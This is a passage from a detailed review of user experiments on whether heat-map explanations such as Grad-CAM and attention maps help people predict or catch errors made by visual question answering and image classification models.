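| Classifier | Question and Grad-CAM map | 73.14% |
| Classifier | Probabilities of all 1,000 answers | 81% |

A classifier did 8 points better with the Grad-CAM map than with general image features, while workers who saw Grad-CAM maps did not do measurably better than workers who saw none. Chandrasekaran and colleagues caution, with good reason, against using these figures to compare the abilities of people and machines, so the figures do not establish that the maps contain information about errors that people fail to extract.

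The classifiers learned from two thirds of the VQA validation set, while a worker had at most 50 examples with feedback. A pattern that a classifier can learn from that many maps may be too faint for a person to notice in 50. The classifier that received the map also received the question. The published results include no classifier that received only the question, so we don't know how much the map contributed.

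The classifier may also have used the map to infer something about which answer the model chose, since a Grad-CAM map belongs to one answer. A real user can simply read the answer. The last row of the table suggests that this information is valuable. The probabilities of all 1,000 answers gave 81 percent accuracy, but the five highest gave only 61.43, probably because the classifier received those five numbers without the answers they belong to. A classifier given the model's answer "2" to "How many people are there?" can learn that this is often a default answer. The workers couldn't do this because the experiment hid the answer.

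The maps may well hold information that people miss. But workers who had received feedback and saw no map did slightly better than the classifier that used the map, so people may be able to learn as much about the model's errors by seeing when it succeeds and fails.

### A gain when the system was wrong

Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, found that explanations helped. They divided 90 participants into six groups of 15. Participants predicted whether a VQA system would answer correctly, stated their confidence, and then saw the true answer and the system's five most likely answers with their probabilities. The control group never saw explanations, while the other groups alternated between five trials with explanations and five without.

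Two groups saw ordinary attention maps, and one of those groups could also edit the maps. A third group saw maps that highlighted whole objects, and a fourth saw boxes around objects, a diagram of how the objects were related, and short texts. The last group saw every kind of explanation. Participants completed as many trials as they could in sessions of up to an hour.

| Group | Trials | Trials per person |
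|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 4,124 | 275 |
| Attention maps | 1,826 | 122 |
| Attention maps with editing | 1,021 | 68 |
| Object maps | 1,435 | 96 |
| Boxes, diagrams and texts | 1,261 | 84 |
| All explanations | 846 | 56 |

Overall accuracy was higher in every explanation group than in the control group. The p-values were below 0.0001 for questions the system got wrong, 0.061 for those it got right, and 0.0001 for all questions together. Alipour and colleagues call the gain significant only where the system was wrong, although the overall p-value is also small. These values probably overstate the certainty because the test compared trials, which came from only 15 people per group, and one unusually cautious person could contribute dozens of them.

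Participants who only became more sceptical would also catch more of the system's errors. But if they doubted right and wrong answers equally, their overall accuracy would rise only if the system was wrong more than half the time. A similar system in the team's next study was right on 64 to 81 percent of questions about objects, attributes and actions. If the system here was about as accurate, scepticism alone would have lowered participants' overall accuracy, which in fact rose. The explanations therefore probably helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones, but the p-values don't show by how much.

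Feedback after every trial can't fully explain why these participants benefited when Chandrasekaran and colleagues' workers did not, because the control group had the same feedback and many more trials. Feedback may still have made the explanations more useful by letting participants learn which maps tended to go with errors. Some of the earlier workers had the same opportunity for 50 pictures and gained nothing, but an hour of practice may work better.

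The questions differed as well. Alipour and colleagues drew on 3,969 pairs of pictures and questions, so participants couldn't learn the model's habits on one question and an explanation had more to add. The researchers also excluded yes/no and counting questions to focus on less obvious answers. Heat-maps are often least informative for the excluded types, so the gain may not extend to the full range of questions people ask.

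Some of the explanations contained information that the system did not have. The boxes, diagrams and texts came from Visual Genome, a dataset in which people had labelled objects and described parts of each photograph. The system's attention only determined which of these annotations participants saw. A participant who read an accurate description of a cluttered scene learned about the picture, and perhaps about how hard the question was, from the people who had written the description. The object maps relied on an image encoder that the answering system did not use. Only the ordinary attention maps were both free of human annotations and part of the computation that produced the answer.

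The time spent on each trial is another possible cause. If participants used the full hour, the control group spent about 13 seconds per trial, the group with attention maps about 30, and the group with all explanations about 64. People who look at a picture for longer may notice more things that could confuse a model, whether or not the map is informative. A control group shown a meaningless map, such as a blob in the centre, would have helped to separate these effects.

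The group that saw all the explanations predicted no better than the others, and some of its members said in interviews that there was too much information or that the explanations contradicted each other. Participants also rated how helpful each explanation was before making their prediction. Higher ratings went with more accurate predictions when the system was right, but with less accurate ones when it was wrong. We would expect this if people tend to predict that the system is right when they like an explanation.

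### Editing the attention map

Participants in the editing group could change the system's attention. They first made a prediction using the system's own map and saw whether the system's answer was right. They then drew a new map on the picture to try to correct a wrong answer or change a right one. The system multiplied its image features by the drawn map, which strengthened the features in the marked areas and weakened the rest. It then produced a second answer.

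This is closer to what developers do than to what users do, because it lets people test how a region affects the answer. If someone marks the banana and the model still answers "hot dog", focusing on the wrong region probably didn't cause the error. Participants got much better at predicting the second answer, but they had already seen the first one and knew whether it was right, which made the second easier to predict.

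On the original task, the editing group was more confident in its first predictions than the other explanation groups but less accurate on average. That is a poor result for users who must accept or reject answers. Alipour and colleagues interpret the higher confidence as a sign of trust and suggest that several rounds of editing might produce more insight. They also point out that the drawn map affects only the picture, while the answer depends on the question too.

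### Predicting which questions a system is good at

The same group then tested whether maps help people learn what a system is good at. In Alipour, Ray and colleagues' *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (2020), participants saw 100 questions in blocks of four. Each block had one question each about an action, an attribute such as colour, an object and a number. After each block, they ranked the four by how well the system had performed.

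The experiment used two systems, an older one and a transformer with the same number of layers and heads as the model in the truck case. For each system, ten people saw its top answers with their probabilities, and ten others also saw the attention map. The researchers measured how closely the participants' rankings correlated with the system's true accuracy on each type of question.

| | Older system | Transformer |
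|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on actions | 81.21% | 88.35% |
| Accuracy on attributes | 70.83% | 86.63% |
| Accuracy on objects | 64.46% | 71.84% |
| Accuracy on counting | 45.78% | 60.14% |
| Final correlation without maps | 0.757 | 0.611 |
| Final correlation with maps | 0.805 | 0.921 |
| p-value for the difference | 0.07 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

The maps seem to have helped with the transformer, but the evidence that they helped with the older system is weak. The difference for the transformer is large partly because the group without maps did poorly, and one or two confused participants can have that effect in a group of ten. Both systems also had the same order of strengths, so someone who guessed from the start that counting is hard and recognising actions is easy would have given the right ranking without learning anything about either system.

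If the result holds, it concerns knowledge about a system rather than about single answers. Ribeiro and colleagues' argument from many explanations supports this kind of knowledge best. How useful it is depends on the system. The older system got about 46 percent of the counting questions right, so a user would be right more often by rejecting all its counts (about 54 percent of the time) than by accepting them all. The transformer was right more than half the time on every type of question, so a user who knew its weaknesses perfectly, but nothing else, would still make the most correct decisions by accepting every answer. That user would have reason to reject some answers only if wrong ones were especially harmful.

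### Equally relevant maps for right and wrong answers

Ray and colleagues asked online workers to predict whether the team's transformer would answer a question about a picture correctly, and paid a bonus for accuracy. Ordinary attention maps did not improve the predictions. Workers who saw only the picture and the question were right 57.18 percent of the time, compared with 56.87 percent for those who also saw an attention map.

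To find out why, the researchers measured each map's relevance by its rank correlation with a human attention map for the same question, taken from Das and colleagues' dataset. Workers predicted "right" more often for sets of questions whose maps were more relevant. They could see whether a map covered the relevant part of the picture, and they acted on it, so two of the three premises behind showing maps to users held.

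The remaining premise, that maps for right answers look different from maps for wrong ones, did not hold. Average relevance was 0.32 for right answers and 0.31 for wrong ones. As the earlier likelihood calculation showed, a difference this small is almost no help to a user in judging whether an answer is right.

Maps that looked more human still differed little between right and wrong answers. Ray and colleagues trained a component to imitate human attention, which raised average relevance to 0.57 for right answers but also to 0.54 for wrong ones. They also searched every layer of the model for the single head whose maps differed most between right and wrong answers, and its averages were 0.35 and 0.31. The human-like maps would look better in a demonstration, but the single head's maps separated right from wrong answers slightly more clearly.

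### Error maps

Ray and colleagues therefore added a second heat-map, which they call an error map, to mark the regions that suggest the model will fail. To make one, they trained another network on the picture, the question, the model's attention weights and its scores for the possible answers. This network compresses each input into 96 numbers, combines them, and outputs the probability that the model's answer is wrong. Grad-CAM then shows which image regions raised that probability. Training requires no labels beyond the correct answers in the VQA dataset.

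In the truck case, the attention map and the error map both cover the truck. A user who sees both can tell that the model used the right part of the picture but may have misread it. Error maps had an average relevance of 0.28 for wrong answers and 0.209 for right ones, a larger difference than for any of the attention maps.

Two more groups of workers saw both an attention map and an error map. Ray and colleagues report each group's accuracy separately for right and wrong answers, so readers can calculate discrimination.

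| Display | Judgements | Right answers predicted "right" | Wrong answers predicted "right" | Discrimination | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 3,300 | 64.0% | 50.7% | 13 points | 57.2% |
| Ordinary attention map | 3,000 | 63.2% | 50.4% | 13 points | 56.9% |
| Best single head and error map | 2,250 | 59.5% | 39.6% | 20 points | 60.0% |
| Human-like attention and error map | 3,960 | 65.2% | 44.9% | 20 points | 60.1% |

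Discrimination rose from 13 to 20 points in both groups with error maps. The group with maps from the single best head was partly just more sceptical, since it accepted 11 points fewer wrong answers but also 4 points fewer right ones. The group with human-like attention maps accepted 6 points fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones, so scepticism can't explain its gain. No group saw only an error map or only an improved attention map, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two helped.

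The abstract claims a much larger effect, an improvement over the baselines "by an expected 30%". In the table, correct predictions rose from 57.2 to 60.1 percent, a gain of about 3 percentage points, or about 5 percent of the original figure. The introduction links the 30 percent to "helpful" maps, which suggests that this figure applies to selected questions. Ray and colleagues call a set of maps helpful if the attention maps are more relevant for right answers than for wrong ones, or if the error maps are more relevant for wrong answers. Nobody can select such a set without knowing which answers are right, so a user can't count on the larger gain.

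Their measure of helpfulness correlates above 0.97 with workers' accuracy, but the correlation is between averages for sets of questions, and averaging removes most of the variation between individual maps. The researchers also show that maps unrelated to the model's reasoning can score well. A blob in the centre of every picture scored 2.35, compared with 0.4 for the ordinary attention map, because the model tends to be right when the relevant object is in the middle.

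Another artificial map showed a central blob when the additional network predicted a right answer and random colours when it predicted a wrong one. It scored 14.51, far above the 4.93 for error maps. The additional network predicts the model's success with about 70 percent accuracy, while workers who saw the error maps reached 60 percent. The workers would probably have done better if they had seen the network's prediction and simply followed it. Error maps do tell users something about errors, but much of the information is lost when the network's output is turned into a coloured region that users have to interpret.

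A developer might still prefer the error map to the probability of failure alone. The probability indicates that the answer about the truck is likely to be wrong, while the map gives a first idea of where to look for the cause. Ray and colleagues tested only whether people could predict failures, not whether the map helps developers find the causes faster.

### Guessing a secret picture

In the failure-prediction experiments, people judged answers they didn't see or need. Ray, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Explain That?*, had people use a VQA system's answers in a game. The computer picks a secret picture from a set of similar ones, and the player tries to identify it by asking the system questions. The player sees all the pictures but doesn't know which one the system is answering about, so can't check the answers by eye. Players who trust a wrong answer may rule out the secret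 picture.

In the main experiment, 69 online workers played 1,469 games with five pictures each. They started each game with ten points and lost one for every question. Most workers alternated between five games without explanations and five with them. One group saw attention maps, another saw the system's answers to five related questions, and a third saw both. The explanations appeared for all five pictures, so players could look for the picture whose explanation best fitted the answer.

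| Explanation | Games won without it | Games won with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention maps | 64.92% | 66.67% | 1.75 points |
| Related questions and answers | 64.54% | 71.48% | 6.94 points |
| Both | 63.25% | 69.03% | 5.78 points |

These differences are between the same group's results with and without explanations. The researchers report larger differences because they use a baseline of 61.15 percent, which comes from the first games of all groups, including players who never saw explanations. Even against that baseline, the 5.5-point gain from attention maps alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.1), whereas the gain from related questions was (p = 0.0019). Explanations helped players in this game, but there is little evidence that the heat-maps were responsible.

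In one game, the related questions helped a player who had learned that the secret picture contained a toilet. The fourth picture had the most obvious toilet, but the related answers suggested that the system also detected one in the fifth, perhaps because it had misidentified a bathtub or sink. The player asked whether there was a sink and then correctly chose the fifth picture. An explanation may be useful just by prompting the right follow-up question, since someone who can ask another question doesn't have to accept or reject an answer outright.

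Three other workers rated how well each explanation fitted the question, picture and answer. Players won fewer games with explanations rated as wrong than with no explanations, while explanations rated as good were not enough to improve results. Ray and colleagues suggest that a wrong explanation makes players doubt a correct answer, as in the gravel example.

The answers may account for some of this harm. Ratings of attention maps correlated with ratings of answers (0.33), so a bad map was more likely to come with a bad answer, which could lose the game by itself. More encouragingly, when most of the system's answers were wrong, players did better if at least one explanation was good (p = 0.013). The good explanation may have helped them recognise the errors, or it may have appeared mostly in games where the system analysed the picture more accurately.

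In another version of the game with 20 pictures, about 60 people in six teams could give up two points each time they wanted to see an explanation. They won 47 percent of the 157 games in which they used explanations and 28 percent of the 49 in which they didn't. But the players chose when to use them, and more motivated or skilful players may have done so more often. The share of games with explanations rose from 61.2 percent in the first half to 91.3 percent in the second. People evidently wanted the explanations enough to give up points for them, but they could have wanted them even if the heat-maps didn't help.

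### Current vision-language models

All these experiments used models from 2021 or earlier. A limited search of preprints found no study that repeated them with heat-maps from a current large vision-language model. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) is a user study with such models, but it concerns written explanations and scores for their quality. We therefore can't infer from the older results how well people would predict the errors of today's systems from their maps, especially since these models make different mistakes and their attention maps vary widely in faithfulness.

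The closest recent test is in *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that has to answer questions about documents from the region it shows the user. The system first produces a heat-map of the parts of the page relevant to the question, then uses it to predict a box around the answer. In the better version, the system crops the page to the box and reads the answer from the crop alone. For example, when asked for the name of the university on a letter, it highlights "Vanderbilt", draws a box around the name and reads "Vanderbilt University" from it.

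The boxes differ between right and wrong answers far more than Ray and colleagues' attention maps did. On average, the box covered 70 percent of the true answer's location when the system was right and 13 percent when it was wrong. Users can also read the text in the box and check whether it answers the question, much as they could follow a path drawn through a maze. Indrehus and colleagues report that 17 participants could reliably distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones and could work out the correct answer from the explanations alone.

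This is a promising result for users, but it comes from a small study of a task that suits the method. The answer to a document question is usually printed on the page, so unlike in the truck case, anyone who can read may be able to check it once they know where to look. Restricting the system to the box also lowers its accuracy. On a large collection of document questions, it answered 61 percent correctly, compared with 80 percent for a similar unrestricted model. The versions that Indrehus and colleagues tested are also small by current standards, with at most 1.3 billion parameters.

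## User experiments: heat-maps in image classification

Selvaraju and colleagues expected heat-maps to help users with image classification in particular, because networks had become about as good at it as people. A classifier picks a category for a picture from a fixed list. The picture is its only input, so a heat-map over the picture covers the whole input.

### Choosing the better of two networks

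In one of two experiments with online workers for the Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 workers maps for photographs that contained exactly two kinds of object. Each map was for one of the two categories, and the workers had to decide which. They were right 61.23 percent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44 percent with Guided Backpropagation alone, while guessing would give 50 percent. This tests whether a map depends on the category it is meant to explain, but the workers weren't judging any output of the network.

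The other experiment, on trust, compared the network VGG-16 with the less accurate AlexNet. They scored 79.09 and 69.20 out of 100 on a standard measure. Fifty-four workers saw a map from each network with the predicted category and rated which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to 2. The ratings favoured VGG-16 by an average of 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that the maps help users trust the model that generalises better.

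The experiment included only pictures that both networks had classified correctly, so that workers couldn't simply prefer the network with the right answer. This left no wrong outputs to reject, so the experiment can't measure discrimination. Suppose one network is right on 80 of 100 pictures and another on 70. A user who picks the better one gets ten more right answers, but still doesn't know which 20 are wrong. The workers also had two maps of the same picture to compare, while a user normally has one.

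Their preference may not reflect what the networks had learned. Guided Backpropagation alone produced most of the effect, and Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps hardly change when random numbers replace a network's weights. So maps from VGG-16 may look better because of how the network is built. Repeating the comparison with untrained versions of both networks would show how much of the preference remains.

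### Learning to predict a classifier

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested whether people can learn from heat-maps how a network behaves and apply this to new pictures. They deliberately used a network with less than the best accuracy so that it would have weaknesses to discover.

Each of the 64 participants predicted whether the network would recognise a cat or a horse in 14 photographs. With each photograph they saw 12 similar pictures from the training data: six in which the network had correctly found the animal, three in which it had missed the animal, and three in which it had wrongly reported one. Half the participants saw heat-maps for these examples and half did not, and half of each group also saw the network's scores. Participants listed features they thought the network used or ignored,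 made their prediction, and earned £0.50 for each correct prediction.

Participants with heat-maps were right 60.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.1 percent for those without (p = 0.045). Over 14 photographs, this is less than one extra correct prediction per person (8.5 instead of 7.7). The heat-maps drew people's attention to features the network was sensitive to, but someone who knows that a network responds to ears, for example, still doesn't know whether the ears in a new picture will raise the score enough.

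During pilot tests, Alqaraawi and colleagues noticed that maps for correct detections were more informative than maps for misses and false alarms, where users most need help. Still, the map for one false alarm was informative. The network reported a train where there was none, and the map highlighted something that looked like a rail. The map for a correctly classified picture of a train also highlighted the rail. A developer could infer from the two maps that the network treats rails as a sign of trains.

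Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, gave people a similar task with three different networks. Participants studied pictures together with the network's predictions and heat-maps, then predicted its output for new pictures without maps. According to Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a systematic review of 68 user studies, the maps helped when a network had a bias that participants needed to detect. They also helped when a network accurately sorted two very similar types of leaf, but not when a network often confused two similar species of fox.

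The location of the colour in a heat-map can reveal a bias or show a novice which part of a leaf matters. But if a network uses the same part of the animal whichever kind of fox it predicts, the location doesn't help explain its choice. A similar problem arises with trucks, because a pickup and a dump truck occupy the same place in the picture. Müller adds that the maps became less helpful across the three experiments as the features separating the two categories became more alike.

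As a control, Colin and colleagues also showed some participants maps that marked eye-catching parts of the picture and were computed without the network. These participants predicted the network's output worse than those who saw no maps. The benefit of the real maps therefore came from what they showed about the network, and not merely from having a coloured overlay.

Heat-maps can also make people's predictions worse. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020), Shen and Huang had people guess which wrong label a network had given to a picture. According to Müller, people who saw the explanations did worse than those who didn't. The maps hurt their guesses when the network had confused things that look alike or had relied on the background. They made no difference when the picture's official label was wrong, or when the network had named another object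 in the picture or relied on only part of the object.

The harm from maps that highlight the background is surprising, since Colin and colleagues found that maps help people detect a bias. The number of possible answers may explain the difference. A person choosing between two categories can learn that one of them goes with a certain background, but someone who has to guess the network's wrong label from many categories may see water highlighted and still not know which water-related category the network predicted.

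### Accepting or rejecting a prediction

In *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested a task closer to the decision users make. Participants saw a picture with the network's label and decided whether the label was right.

Müller reports that heat-maps didn't improve people's decisions about whether to rely on the network when the pictures showed everyday objects. They had no overall effect for dog breeds either, and they made decisions worse when the dog pictures were adversarial, meaning altered to fool the network. Müller suggests that people who don't know the breeds follow the map and agree with the network even when it is wrong. Participants did no better with heat-maps than with maps that marked eye-catching parts of the picture without using the network, and AI experts gained no more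 from heat-maps than laypeople did.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies of 50 online workers each. The researchers hid the category names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The pictures showed either birds of 200 species, which most people can't tell apart, or everyday objects.

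Besides Grad-CAM, they tested BagNet, a network that collects evidence from small regions of the picture. It makes one heat-map for each category and predicts the category whose map has the highest total, so the maps are faithful by construction. They also tested two networks that explain a prediction by matching parts of the picture to patches from training photographs. We can calculate discrimination from the results.

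| Explanation and pictures | Right predictions judged right | Wrong predictions judged right | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5 points |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18 points |
| Grad-CAM, everyday objects | 70.8% | 55.2% | 16 points |
| BagNet, everyday objects | 66.0% | 64.4% | 2 points |
| Matching patches (ProtoPNet), birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 20 points |
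| Matching patches in a decision tree (ProtoTree), birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3 points |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every kind of explanation. BagNet did much better than Grad-CAM on birds and much worse on everyday objects, so neither was reliably better at helping people spot errors. BagNet's 2 points on everyday objects also show that people can be almost unable to tell right predictions from wrong ones even when the heat-map is completely faithful.

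Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias, arguing that people who receive an explanation tend to believe the prediction. The experiment can't establish that the explanations caused this acceptance, because it had no group without them. Such a group would have had nothing to judge, since the category names were hidden. Participants may instead have tended to answer "right" when unsure. Either way, they were poor at separating right from wrong predictions using the explanations alone.

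The rows for matching patches may be unfair to those two networks. *HIVE* hid some of the numbers that the networks use and sorted the patches by category. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises this as the opposite of the way many such networks work. The criticism doesn't apply to the heat-maps.

### Four maps side by side

In their main task, Kim and colleagues showed four maps for the same picture, each for a different category, and asked which category was correct. They also asked which one the network had chosen. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. With Grad-CAM, participants picked the category in question this often:

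| | Birds, network right | Birds, network wrong | Objects, network right | Objects, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct category | 71.2% | 26.4% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| The network's choice | 69.2% | 53.6% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

When the network misidentified a bird, participants identified the network's prediction about twice as often as they identified the correct species. The maps thus gave them some indication of which species the network had predicted, but almost no indication of which was correct. This makes sense because a Grad-CAM map shows only the network's support for a category.

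A user who accepted every prediction would be right only when the network was right. The participants were wrong on 28.8 percent of the birds that the network got right, and right on 26.4 percent of those it got wrong. At these rates, they would be right more often than a user who accepts everything only if the network were right less than about 48 percent of the time.

Even when the maps fully determined the prediction, participants found them hard to read. To find BagNet's choice, they only had to pick the map with the most red and least blue. They did so for 50.4 percent of the birds the network classified correctly and 30.0 percent of those it got wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude that the maps for a network's top few categories look alike to people.

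Participants nevertheless valued the explanations. On average, they said they would prefer a network without explanations only if it were 6.2 percent more accurate for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds for education, and 10.9 percent more accurate for high-risk uses, such as autonomous driving. They would thus give up more accuracy for explanations where errors would do more harm, although these explanations had done little to help them spot errors.

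### Different methods win on different measures

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME on users' trust and satisfaction, users' ability to predict the network's behaviour, and computed measures such as deletion tests. Just under 170 people with degrees in information or communication technology each saw maps from one of the three methods.

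Participants worked through 12 categories of everyday photographs. For each category, they looked at three pictures with heat-maps and estimated what percentage of the category's pictures the network classified correctly. They then saw six more pictures without heat-maps and predicted which the network would get right.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy, in points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
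| Wrong predictions about single pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Trust in the network, from 1 to 5 | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Satisfaction with the maps, from 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |

Participants estimated accuracy significantly better with Grad-CAM than with the other two methods. They also predicted single pictures better with it, but this difference was significant only against LIME. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, so a questionnaire would not have shown which maps helped most. Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of the seven computed measures, including the deletion test, but its maps barely changed in Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test, so computed measures give conflicting results for it.

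How the maps were displayed may explain some of Grad-CAM's advantage. Grad-CAM's colours lay over a clearly visible photograph. The photograph was faint behind the LIME maps and absent behind the Guided Backpropagation maps, so participants who saw those maps had to match them to the original picture above. Kares and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that earlier studies also found Grad-CAM better than the alternatives in at least some tasks. They note that in Colin and colleagues' study, Grad-CAM improved predictions for only one of the three networks.

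The experiment had no group without heat-maps, so we can use it to compare the methods with each other but not to tell whether any of them helped. The error rates for single pictures were not far below the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin. If the network classified more than 63 percent of those pictures correctly, a participant who always predicted success would have done better than the Grad-CAM group.

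The researchers also tested whether the computed measures predict how well people estimate accuracy. Maps with better deletion scores went with better estimates in two of the three groups, and so did maps that concentrated more on the labelled object. For several other measures, better scores went with worse estimates, as with insertion scores among participants who saw LIME maps. Kim and colleagues had found almost no relation between how well Grad-CAM located an object and how much participants believed the prediction. Developers therefore can't assume that users will do better with a heat-map method because it has better computed scores.

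### Müller's review of 68 studies

Because tasks and results vary so much, a few well-known experiments could easily give the wrong impression. Earlier reviews covered all kinds of explanation and usually included at most a few studies on how heat-maps affect people's performance in image classification. Müller searched four databases in February 2024 and followed citations, finding 68 studies in 52 publications. The review has since appeared in the peer-reviewed *International Journal of Human-Computer Interaction*.

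Müller's review included studies that used real heat-maps from real deep networks and measured what people did, such as how accurately they decided or how long they took. It excluded studies that measured only trust or satisfaction. It accepted related tasks such as visual question answering and set no minimum for study quality. Only 52.9 percent of the studies reported a statistical analysis of people's performance. At least 61.8 percent tested laypeople, 8.8 percent tested experts in the subject of the pictures, and 5.9 percent tested AI experts. Grad-CAM appeared in 57.4 percent of the studies.

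Forty-seven studies compared heat-maps with no explanation. Some had several conditions or measures and so reported more than one kind of result.

| Result compared with no explanation | Studies, of 47 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 26 | 55.3% |
| No effect | 33 | 70.2% |
| Cost | 14 | 29.8% |

These counts don't show how large or consistent the effects were. A study that found a benefit overall but harm in one condition counts in both rows. Small studies often miss real effects, while studies with many conditions are more likely to find some benefit or harm by chance. Müller warns against reading too much into the percentages and relies mainly on grouping the studies by the task participants did.

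### Tasks about the network and tasks about the picture

Müller first divides the studies by whether the task focuses people on the AI or on the image. In an AI-focused task, people might predict the network's output or report a bias, while in an image-focused task they might name a bird's species with the network's help. Of the studies, 54.4 percent used AI-focused tasks, 39.7 percent used image-focused tasks, and the rest used both.

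Within each group, Müller recorded the participants' task and what they had to understand to do it well. Colin and colleagues' three experiments show why both matter. Participants predicted the network's output in all three, but they had to detect a bias in one, learn a successful strategy in another, and understand a confusion between similar categories in the last.

Among AI-focused tasks, heat-maps helped most consistently when people were looking for bugs and biases. They also helped people learn how a network succeeds at a difficult distinction, but not why it confuses similar categories. Results were mixed in experiments where people had to work out which image features affect the network's performance, including the VQA failure-prediction experiments.

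Müller found no convincing evidence that heat-maps help people classify images, whether the images are easy or hard. In one study, people estimated ages from photographs of faces. Maps didn't help, presumably because people know where to look but can't convert wrinkles into a number of years. Specialists who searched sonar images for mines were also no more accurate with maps.

This difference arises because a heat-map shows where a network found its evidence. Users can tell from that location whether the network uses a caption or the background. The location helps less when they must decide what an object is, because they can usually find the object themselves and need to know what its features mean.

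The main exception among image-focused tasks was category learning. People who were shown maps as feedback while learning to tell similar categories apart later classified new pictures more accurately. A novice often doesn't know which part of a bird or a leaf to examine, so it helps to be shown where to look. In the Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues had written that once a system is much stronger than people, the purpose of explanations is to teach them. Learners benefit because the network is right, and they don't have to catch its errors.

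Müller found a similar pattern in the cases where maps help. In AI-focused tasks, maps mostly helped when the network was wrong, as in Alipour and colleagues' VQA experiment. One proposed reason is that people expect a network to do well on pictures they find easy themselves, and an odd map corrects that expectation. In image-focused tasks, where the user wants the correct answer about the image, maps helped only when the network was right, since a map for a wrong output points people to misleading evidence.

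### How typical the single experiments are

The small gain that Alqaraawi and colleagues measured fits the review's finding that maps can help in AI-focused tasks, but not reliably. Nguyen and colleagues' null result is typical of image-focused tasks. Harm like that in Shen and Huang's experiment is less common, but 14 of the 47 studies found some negative effect.

*HIVE*, by Kim and colleagues, is one of only two studies that found that heat-maps helped people classify everyday pictures. Müller discounts both because they compared performance with chance. Participants in *HIVE* had only the maps to guide them, so beating a random guess was a weak test. The study's finding that people often believe wrong predictions is more typical. Müller lists several studies in which heat-maps made people agree with a network more often without making their decisions more accurate. In one, by Maehigashi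 and colleagues, well-placed maps led people to agree with the network whether it was right or wrong. In another, by Cau and colleagues, maps made people agree more with the network's low-confidence predictions and less with its high-confidence ones.

The review includes these experiments, so it doesn't independently confirm them. Müller also developed the categories after seeing the results, so the match between task and benefit is an explanation that still needs testing in new experiments. Kares and colleagues' study, which came too late for the review, doesn't test it because all the participants saw heat-maps.

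The line between the two kinds of task is also least clear where it matters most to users. Müller notes that accepting or rejecting a network's prediction for a picture counts as AI-focused, while deciding whether a word matches part of a picture counts as image-focused, although the two tasks have the same structure. The user's decision involves both the network and the picture. A map can help by showing that the network relied on the background, but if the network relied on the right object and misclassified it, the user still has to know what the object is.

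Many researchers have tried adding this missing information to heat-maps, for example by showing training pictures that the network treats as similar to the highlighted region. Of the 25 studies that compared plain heat-maps with extended versions or other explanations, 76 percent found the plain maps inferior. Müller notes that researchers often design such studies to show off a new method, so this figure probably overstates how often the alternatives are better.

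## User experiments: written explanations, confidence and other signals

A heat-map can show that a model relied on the truck in an image, but not what about the truck made it answer "pickup". A written explanation could mention the open cargo bed, and a confidence score could show how likely the answer is to be right. If people judge answers well with these signals, the weakness is specific to heat-maps. Otherwise, it comes partly from explanations in general or from how people use them.

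### Systems that received grey pictures

In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) tested whether written explanations help people notice a fault in VQA systems. They secretly gave the systems grayscale versions of colour pictures to simulate a broken camera sensor. Participants saw the pictures in colour, together with the question and the system's answer.

The experiment used three small systems. One was Park and colleagues' model, which answers first and then justifies its answer. The other two produce the answer and explanation together in one sentence. Half of the questions were about everyday photographs and half about computer-drawn scenes of coloured shapes. Sieker and colleagues kept only questions that a system answered correctly when the image was in colour and wrongly when it was in grey, so the missing colour probably caused each error.

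Eighty people saw only the answers, and 80 others also saw the explanations. Each person judged 32 items, a mixture of right answers from colour pictures and wrong answers from grey ones, which gave 5,120 judgements. For each item, participants marked whether the answer was correct, then rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the system recognised colours, shapes and materials, understood the scene, and was competent overall. The table shows simple averages over the four combinations of system and type of picture.

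| Rating, from 1 to 5 | Grey, answer only | Grey, with explanation | Colour, answer only | Colour, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises colours | 1.74 | 2.20 | 4.45 | 4.43 |
| Recognises shapes | 2.18 | 2.77 | 4.44 | 4.42 |
| Recognises materials | 1.88 | 2.52 | 4.32 | 4.38 |
| Understands the scene | 1.96 | 2.44 | 4.48 | 4.40 |
| Competent overall | 1.71 | 2.05 | 4.48 | 4.29 |

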